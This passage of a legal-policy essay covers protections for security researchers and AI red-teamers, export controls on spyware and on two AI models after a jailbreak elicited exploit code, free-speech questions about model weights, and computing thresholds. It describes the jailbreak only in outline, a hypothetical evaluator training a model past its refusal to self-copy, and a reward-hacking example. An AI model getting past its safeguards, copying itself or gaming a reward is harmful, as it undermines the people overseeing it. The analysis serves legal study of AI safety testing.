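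The permanent exemptions do cover tools. An encryption researcher may build the tools she needs and give them to a collaborator or to someone who will verify her results. A security tester may distribute tools, provided that the tools do not "otherwise violate" the ban on tools. This condition nearly cancels the permission. A court could preserve the permission by applying the condition only to tools that are illegal for some other reason, such as being marketed to pirates. The official edition marks two apparent drafting errors in the sentence containing this condition.

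### Exemptions that expire every three years

The Librarian first adopted a general exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. It covered mainly consumer devices, cars and some medical devices. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, from TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, describes the exemption's scope as tightly limited. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2018 and removed the limits on types of device, then in 2021 dropped the condition that researchers break no other law, though other laws still apply to them. The current version (Federal Register, 2024) requires that the research be solely for finding or fixing security flaws and take place in an environment designed to avoid harm.

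Because this exemption lifts the ban itself, it protects researchers from private lawsuits over circumvention as well as from prosecution. Its weakness is that it expires. Supporters of a new exemption have to show that the ban harms lawful uses, or probably will within three years. Renewing an exemption requires little more than a sworn statement that the need continues. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office announced on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn meaningful objections. If the Librarian agrees, the security exemption will last until October 2030.

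### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under section 1030, the federal hacking statute. The department took most of its definition of good faith from the copyright exemption. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors should consider both the person's conduct and intent. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from a device's owner isn't acting in good faith, even if they call it research. The department's announcement, reprinted in Legal News (2022), adds that prosecutors must consult its computer crime section before bringing any charge under the statute. If that section advises against charging, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval.

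The consultation rule may be the most useful part, because a specialist sees each case before it reaches a court. But the policy doesn't affect civil claims, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* concludes that it gives researchers no concrete assurance against liability. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, so a researcher in California could still face charges under the state's own hacking law. In a statement reposted by Dissent (2022) in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the policy but thought it didn't go far enough. The word "solely" is one reason for doubt, since most researchers also want to be paid, publish or become better known.

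The policy is in the Justice Department's manual, which the attorney general can rewrite without asking Congress. The department keeps the 2022 announcement in a web archive with a warning that it may be outdated. Archiving the announcement doesn't repeal the policy, but a researcher can't tell from that page whether the policy still applies.

### European statutes and proposals

Belgium has protected security researchers by statute since February 2023. They may look for flaws without the owner's permission if they mean no harm, do only what is necessary, and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. A 2024 law kept this protection and set deadlines of 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full report. Researchers also need the centre's consent to publish. This gives companies time to fix flaws, but the law would have done little to help Felten, whose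 dispute was about publishing.

Portugal added a similar provision to its cybercrime law through a decree in December 2025. Researchers must report flaws immediately, may not seek financial gain beyond normal professional pay, and may not use methods such as phishing, installing malware or overloading a system. Within ten days of a flaw being fixed, they must also delete any data they obtained. These rules are more useful than a general demand for good faith because researchers can check them before starting work. Neither country can bind prosecutors abroad, though, and researchers often don't know where a server is.

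Britain and Germany have so far offered researchers less protection. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government wanted to add a defence for researchers to the Computer Misuse Act. In July 2026 *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) still listed that act among the broad and ambiguous laws that deter researchers. Germany's justice ministry drafted an exclusion in 2024. Under that draft, access would not have been unauthorised if the researcher intended to find and report a flaw and needed the access to do so. The government collapsed before parliament could pass the draft. The next government promised reform, but no law had passed by August 2026. The German draft would have protected researchers better than a British-style defence, because prosecutors would have had to prove that the exclusion didn't apply.

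### Whether protection changes what researchers do

There is much better evidence that legal risk deters research than that exemptions encourage it. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed twenty researchers and found that they saw both section 1201 and the hacking statute as legal risks (Help Net Security, *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*). They found some interviewees through others, so the sample may overrepresent people with the same worries. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of legal trouble. According to a summary by Pisaniello and colleagues, some researchers abandoned projects, kept flaws to themselves or left the field. Armed police turned up after one researcher emailed people to warn them about a security incident.

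These accounts show that fear stops some work, but not how much, or how much of it an exemption would restore. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants look for flaws in voting machines. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) state under oath that the organisers intend to continue the event provided the exemption is renewed. Blaze and Bellovin helped win the exemption in 2015, so they are not neutral, but they know the event well.

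The same petition shows the limits of the exemption. One of the two still received threats of litigation over his research on voting systems during the previous three years, and they also know of software makers who threatened journalists. In a separate petition for the same exemption, *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Specter (2026) reports that many researchers still face legal threats. An exemption doesn't stop a company from threatening to sue, but it gives the researcher a better reason to ignore the threat and probably makes it easier for a university's lawyers to support her.

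### Protection for people who test AI

In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether to extend this protection to AI. Jonathan Weiss had requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. The security company HackerOne and other supporters wanted it to cover research on trustworthiness more generally, including discriminatory answers, sexual images and copied material. They argued that the security exemption might not cover this work, because a racist answer isn't obviously a security flaw. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, supported protecting this research. Opponents included the organisations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption. They pointed out that televisions and disc players now contain AI too.

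The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the researchers' request for an exemption, although it called their research socially important and probably lawful under copyright. The researchers had complained that companies could close their accounts, limit how many requests they sent, and use filters to block certain prompts. The office found that typing prompts designed to get past a filter probably doesn't violate section 1201. The obstacle was companies' terms of service, and no copyright exemption can stop a company from closing an account.

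This reasoning seems right. The decision also gave testers some reassurance, which is why the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls it a partial win. But the centre warns that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal, and that the hacking statute may still apply. The Copyright Office invited the researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that section 1201 itself was the obstacle.

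The other proposals deal more directly with the companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. In January 2026, HackerOne published standard terms that a company can adopt to authorise such testing (HackerOne, 2026). A company's promise can be stronger than a prosecutor's because the hacking statute depends on authorisation, which only the company can give. But a company has less reason to sign if it has more to hide. HackerOne, whose business is arranging this kind of testing, had also asked the White House for government-led work on clear legal protections for AI research (HackerOne, 2025).

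### When the test is the forbidden act

None of these proposals would protect a tester from a ban on a dangerous capability. Suppose a law forbids anyone to cause an AI system to copy itself, and an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can do it. She gives the model access to its own weights and some rented computers, and instructs it to start a copy. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, so if it refuses, she may train it until it stops refusing. She has then deliberately done what the law forbids, and may have made the model more dangerous than when she received it. Her intent to test the model doesn't excuse her, and the developer's permission can't either, because then every developer could exempt itself.

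A carelessly drafted ban could remove legal protection that evaluators already have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act exempts security testing only if the testing breaks no other law, so an evaluator whose test violated the new ban would lose that exemption. The ban therefore needs its own exemption, which could depend on who the evaluator is, why she is testing or how she does it.

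An exemption for accredited laboratories is the easiest to apply, because a court can check a certificate. In 2024 the Copyright Office used this approach for researchers at nonprofit, accredited universities who run statistical analyses on large collections of books and films. Researchers from other universities may log in to a collection but may not download copies, and the host must protect it with effective security measures. This arrangement would suit model weights well. However, it shuts out independent researchers, and Specter notes that many official actions to protect consumers began with flaws that independent researchers had found. A company would also have an incentive to set up an accredited laboratory and move its forbidden development there. If the accrediting body depends on the industry, it may turn away the industry's critics.

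An exemption for good-faith research would cover outside researchers, but a company could describe almost anything as a safety evaluation. This is a particular problem for bans on self-improvement, because an experiment that measures whether a model can improve its own training may also improve the model. Good faith is also hard to judge until after the experiment, which is too late if a copy of the model has already spread.

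A research exemption is easier to inspect if it sets conditions on how the test is run. A law could require computers with no outside connection, notice to a regulator before the test, complete records, and deletion of any model that the test made more dangerous. The notice should go to the regulator rather than to the developer, who might threaten legal action, as the music industry did against Edward Felten. The likely abuse is that a company meets every condition but keeps what it learned about building the system. A small laboratory may also be unable to afford the required equipment, which a large developer already has.

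The exemption should probably depend mainly on whether researchers meet set conditions, with accreditation also required for tests that involve the weights of the most capable models. Good faith is better as an additional requirement than as the only one. A ban's definition should exclude people who only type prompts into a public chatbot, so that they don't need an exemption. The exemption also has to cover suppliers of test software, because few evaluators build all their own. The rule for encryption research, which lets people share tools with collaborators and with those who check their results, is a better model than the exemptions issued every three years.

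## Licences for named products, users and uses

A government can avoid most arguments about definitions by restricting a named product, a named customer or a particular use. A company whose product is named in an order doesn't have to interpret terms such as "standard execution path". European export law now restricts some surveillance technology according to its use, and the United States has blacklisted several spyware makers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences for two named AI models.

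### What the exporter knows about repression

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 keeps the Wassenaar list, including the control on tools for intrusion software, and adds a rule for surveillance products not on the list. A product is a *cyber-surveillance item* if its maker specially designed it for the covert surveillance of people, by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. In guidelines from October 2024, the European Commission explains that the product must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it can have other uses. This resembles the German constitutional court's purpose test, and it fits spyware much better than the Wassenaar definition does. A penetration-testing framework probably falls outside the EU definition, because its makers designed it to find weaknesses in networks.

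Most sales of an unlisted item need no licence, even if the item meets the definition. Under Article 5, the exporter needs a licence if a national authority has warned it that the buyer may intend to use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intention from its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

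The rule is based on the customer, and Anderson's evidence distinguishing FinFisher from testing tools also came from looking at customers. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "aware" as positive knowledge, so a possibility of misuse isn't enough, although member states may extend the duty to exporters with grounds for suspicion. The Commission also expects exporters to investigate their customers, but a company that asks few questions is still less likely to learn anything that would trigger the duty.

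There is little public evidence on whether this duty has stopped any sales, and a company that quietly turned a customer away would leave none. The best-known failure since 2021 was a licensing decision that a better definition wouldn't have changed. In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece licensed the spyware company Intellexa to sell its Predator spyware to Madagascar, as the Greek government acknowledged a year later. The Wassenaar entries already covered such products, so Intellexa had to apply for a licence, and officials approved the sale.

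### Blacklisting spyware companies

Exporters generally need a licence to supply American goods or software to the foreign companies and other bodies on the *Entity List*. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added two Israeli companies, Candiru and NSO Group, because foreign governments had used their spyware against journalists, activists and officials. NSO makes Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware. The department added several Intellexa companies in July 2023.

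A listing restricts a spyware maker's purchases, such as American servers and software, but not its sales, so NSO could go on selling Pegasus abroad with Israel's permission.

The listing hurt NSO. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks about buying its technology after the White House objected, and NSO lobbied hard to get off the list. But the company survived. In September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found a Pegasus attack on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington. The attack worked on the latest version of Apple's software and didn't require the victim to click on anything. The same month, Citizen Lab reported attempts to infect the phone of a former Egyptian member of parliament with Predator, some of them after the Intellexa listing. The listing also didn't stop American investors from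 buying control of NSO in 2025.

A list of names also has to be updated, because companies can change their names. Candiru had already changed its name several times, and its entry on the list includes aliases. But the process is fairly open. Officials from several departments decide on each addition, the Commerce Department publishes it with reasons, and the company can apply to come off the list. Anthropic, by contrast, learned of its restriction from a private letter.

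### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. AI developers call a technique for getting past a model's safeguards a *jailbreak*.

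At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required a licence to export either model or to release it to a foreign national anywhere, including people in the United States who weren't permanent residents. This also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main instruction, which begins, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

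Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he gave no details. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

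On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the whole requirement, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement inconveniences programmers, including some who fix security flaws.

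### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company, in what lawyers call an *"is informed" letter*, that a particular export needs a licence because the risk of such a use is unacceptable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent similar letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never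 used this power before.

Both provisions depend on an export, a re-export or a transfer. A Fable user sends a prompt to a computer that Anthropic controls and receives an answer, but the model's weights don't move. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this kind of use doesn't fit the rules. For foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the rule on deemed exports, which applies to a *release* of technology or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access isn't enough. Fable's users see neither its weights nor its code. The deemed export rule also excludes *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

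Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. It also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. This second argument is weaker, because legislators sometimes pass bills just to settle a doubt. The bureau's guidance that a tester exports nothing by running hacking tools on an American server is stronger evidence than the bill.

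Three days after the letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offered a serious defence of the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling its legal framework at least plausible. He considers the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model separately. The weights are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. Letting a foreign employee handle them is a deemed export, although Rozenshtein warns that restricting such employees might shut out researchers needed to fix the problem.

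A model's answers may give the government its best argument for controlling ordinary users. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The United States already controls know-how for developing intrusion software, so an answer that shows a foreign user how to build an exploit may release controlled know-how even if the model's weights are never transferred. But this argument would justify a licence only for certain answers, not for a translation or a recipe. Some answers about exploits would also fall under the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure or under License Exception ACE. Harvard Law Review also points out that Lutnick's letter covered the models and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help people make.

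The government could also argue that access indirectly gives away the technology through *distillation*, in which a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The exclusion for object code is a good reply because it shows that the deemed export rule allows some risk of reconstruction.

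The procedure is easier to defend than the scope. The 2018 act lists informing a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control, so Congress clearly anticipated such letters. The act also exempts the department's work under it from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. If a jailbreak did give attackers a powerful weapon, it would be unreasonable to wait 60 days for public comment before acting.

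However, the interim power applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments. That process must include public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed this process and whether it had tested other models by the same standard. The provision on military intelligence doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported a military intelligence risk, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

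The order was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees with access to the weights, at least where the risk of diversion was real, but probably unlawful as applied to most ordinary users. Another statute might not have helped. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions could restrict access to a model more easily. However, the law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", and whether a model's answers are such materials would be open to dispute.

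Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under both export and sanctions law, and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The control ended a week later, and the case doesn't appear to have produced a ruling on what counts as an export.

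When a challenged control ends, the government typically argues that the lawsuit over it is moot. It did so after it stopped regulating 3D-printed gun files under its arms export rules, as the US District Court for the Western District of Texas recounts in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Courts don't always accept this argument, since an agency could otherwise drop a control before losing in court and bring it back afterwards. But a control that lasts 18 days can easily go unreviewed, and the government can then use the same legal theory in its next letter.

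### What a name leaves out

Naming the models removed nearly all doubt about which products the order covered. Anthropic knew within minutes which two they were, whereas HP needed expensive legal advice about the intrusion software control. Some doubt would have returned if Anthropic had retrained Fable 5 slightly and released it under another name. It was less clear what the order prohibited, because naming the models didn't settle what "export" meant.

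The order also gave other developers no rule to follow. If Anthropic's tests were right, several models that stayed on the market could do what had alarmed the government. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two possible reasons for restricting a model. One is that it gives an adversary something new. Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit, which counts heavily against the order on this theory. The other is that the model has a sensitive capability, even if other available models have it too. This theory could cover nearly every leading model, but Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and because officials may lack the technical knowledge to judge what is new. The government never made clear which theory it was using. Hoefer notes that it already had a centre that tests models but no published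 standard connecting test results to restrictions.

In his first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic clearly which products needed a licence, but he set no standard for when officials should impose or lift such a requirement. The Supreme Court emphasised the need for guidelines of this kind in *Kolender*. In the second letter, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

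That discretion mattered more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled it a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record justifying those actions "slim". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a split panel of the federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. This history doesn't prove that the June letter was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion much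 easier to test.

A law can name a product and still provide a fair procedure. In 2024 Congress named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, in a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless ByteDance sold it. ByteDance had 270 days before the ban took effect and could challenge the law directly in a federal appeals court. The president could extend the ban to other foreign-controlled apps that met the law's definition, but only after public notice and a report to Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Officials still had discretion over enforcement, which President Trump repeatedly postponed.

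For emergencies, the Commerce Department already has a quicker tool that still produces a general rule. It can place an item in a temporary category, called 0Y521, by publishing a technical description that takes effect at once. In January 2020 it used this category to control certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Mayer Brown suggests the same approach for AI models, so that all developers would know which technical features concern the government. Officials would again face the difficulty of writing a definition, but the control would expire unless the department renewed it, which would give them a regular chance to correct mistakes.

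The government has moved towards a more regular system since June. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government still hadn't published its framework for access to new models, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

### When software is speech

Licences for software face a constitutional limit that licences for machine tools don't. The United States used to control exports of strong encryption software much as it controlled exports of weapons, and two academics challenged the rules in the 1990s.

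Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no court review. The decision isn't binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000.

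Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming, but accepted that what code does can justify regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the relaxed rules.

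In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine appealed against an order to take down DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. The appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld the order, because the ban on circumvention tools targeted the program's ability to unlock films, regardless of any ideas it expressed. Such a law has to serve a substantial government interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, which is a much easier test to meet than the one for censorship of ideas. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves would have a similar defence because it would target what the system does, but a ban on publishing research about self-copying would not.

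### The exclusion for published material

Congress and the agencies have built some protection for speech into export law. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, the export rules generally don't cover software or technology that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. But they still cover some published encryption software and certain published files that let a machine produce a gun, so the Commerce Department doesn't always exempt a published file that works like a dangerous product.

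Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used this exclusion because so many people had access to Fable. But the company had published neither the weights nor the code. It also can't easily argue both that access reveals nothing about the model and that access publishes it, so it could use the second argument only as a fallback. If letting one foreigner use Fable releases the technology, offering it to hundreds of millions of people looks a lot like publishing it. However, the terms of use might still count as restrictions on passing it on.

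The exclusion fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can download them. This raises the same problem as Metasploit, because a company that publishes a dangerous model's weights may avoid a licence that a more cautious company needs. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the problem as recognised but effectively unsolvable, since nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication. However, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For the weights, the last chokepoint is just before publication, when a licence requirement is hardest to justify under free-speech law.

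### Why a licence to publish is suspect

A *prior restraint* is an official ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. A speaker who risks punishment afterwards can still publish and defend that decision before a jury, but refusing a licence stops the speech before a jury can judge it.

The Supreme Court set out the usual safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must grant the licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The court must decide quickly, and the censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system that doesn't depend on the content of speech doesn't need all these safeguards, but it still needs clear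 standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court.

Lutnick's letter would have failed both tests if they applied. It took effect until further notice, set no criteria for a licence and left it to Anthropic or its customers to sue. The government would answer that running a model is a commercial service, and that these safeguards no more apply to it than to a machine tool. The constitutional question therefore depends heavily on whether a model, or access to one, counts as speech.

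### The dispute over model weights

The encryption cases protected source code because people read it. A programmer can learn an encryption method, for example, by reading Bernstein's program. Rozenshtein, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for machines. Nobody can learn much by reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

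This seems the better view of the weights alone, though it isn't conclusive. Researchers exchange weights and use software to study what a model has learned, so weights can communicate something to an expert. The court in *Junger* also rejected the idea that code has to be readable to most people. But few people download weights for this purpose, and a law could protect those who do with a research exemption.

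The argument for protection is stronger when it starts from what models produce. One article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls language models a form of "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. On that view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the think tank TechFreedom, relies partly on the public's right to information and partly on a right to editorial control. The right to information avoids the question of whether a model is a speaker, because a person who asks Fable about an election has a right to receive information regardless of who or what wrote the answer.

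Editorial control is a less certain basis. Developers decide what their models should refuse to discuss, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about users' posts as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same would hold if a company left those choices to an AI system. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published on Lawfare, also argues that a chatbot's answer is hard to describe as a message from one person to another, because the chatbot may say that Paul was the best Beatle when the user and everyone at the company disagree. The article accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment.

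These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different acts. A ban on training a model that can copy itself regulates building a machine, and a court would probably treat it much as *Corley* treated DeCSS. A rule that a chatbot may not criticise the government would be censorship even if weights were not speech. Restrictions on publication and public access fall somewhere in between. Mark and Scher call restrictions on open release or on access through a developer's servers an administrative prior restraint, even though they doubt that weights are protected speech. They consider a system for classifying AI research as secret a more traditional prior restraint, which makes sense because it would stop scientists from sharing their findings with one another.

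The safest course for legislators is to assume that some of these claims will succeed. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The statute could list the grounds for refusal and set a deadline of, say, 30 days. To block publication for longer, officials would have to persuade a judge, who could examine secret evidence in private. The government would lose some speed and flexibility, but developers would get most of what the June letter lacked.

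## Computing thresholds and capability tests as legal triggers

Under a licensing law, developers need to know which models require a licence, preferably before they pay to train one. Nobody can yet measure a model's danger directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that there is no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Engineering methods for nuclear reactors and aircraft depend on listing the ways a system might fail, which is hard for a model with thousands of uses. Legislators have therefore chosen something easier to measure, usually the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A *computing threshold* is a legal trigger set at some total of these operations.

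### Why proxies stop working

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what legislators care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term *governance misspecification* for a rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research. In one example from 2016, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses without finishing the race.

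A rough proxy can still make a good law. Some people drive dangerously below 55 miles an hour and others safely above it, but "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely". Other proxies fail quickly. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. In 1992 Congress made the makers of digital music recorders pay royalties, but the law's definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. A court held that an early MP3 player was therefore exempt, and the statute was obsolete within six years.

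Export law set an early computing threshold based on the length of encryption keys. A key is a secret number used to scramble a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government let companies export software with 40-bit keys fairly freely and restricted longer ones, presumably because its intelligence agencies could break the short ones. In 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations. The government raised the limit to 56 bits in the late 1990s, which makes a search 65,536 times longer. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The Wassenaar export control list still uses 56 bits, although ordinary browsers and phones now use 128 or more. Nearly every product exceeds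 the limit, so the rules rely on exceptions to separate sensitive products from ordinary ones.

The limit on exporting supercomputers had a similar history. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the government set it at 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 and raised it six times, reaching 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit accounted for faster computers but not for clusters, because the speed of a single machine no longer limited what a buyer could do.

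AI thresholds can fail in both ways, and adjusting them is politically harder. Officials raised the limits on encryption and supercomputers as the products became common, which pleased exporters. To keep covering a fixed AI capability, they would have to lower the threshold as developers learned to train more efficiently, and each change would bring smaller companies under the law.

### The thresholds in force and proposed

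| Law or proposal | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ operations, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation and copyright duties | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; $500 million annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Reports on new models and on incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
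| New York's RAISE Act | The same two figures | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing; $500 million annual revenue | Ability to shut systems down, incident reports, emergency orders | Introduced in July 2026 |
| US control on model weights | More than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights are public | Export licence | Abandoned in May 2025 |

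None of these thresholds makes a model illegal. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) comes closest. It bars a large developer from building or running such a model in the state until the developer has filed a statement identifying itself and its owners, with a penalty of $1,000 a day. Legislators can tolerate a rough proxy when a mistake means extra paperwork for a company, but in a criminal ban the same mistake could send someone to prison or leave a dangerous system legal.

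The European threshold is the most flexible, because evidence about a particular model can override it in either direction. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but the Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption. The lower figure of 10²³ is only guidance, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10²².

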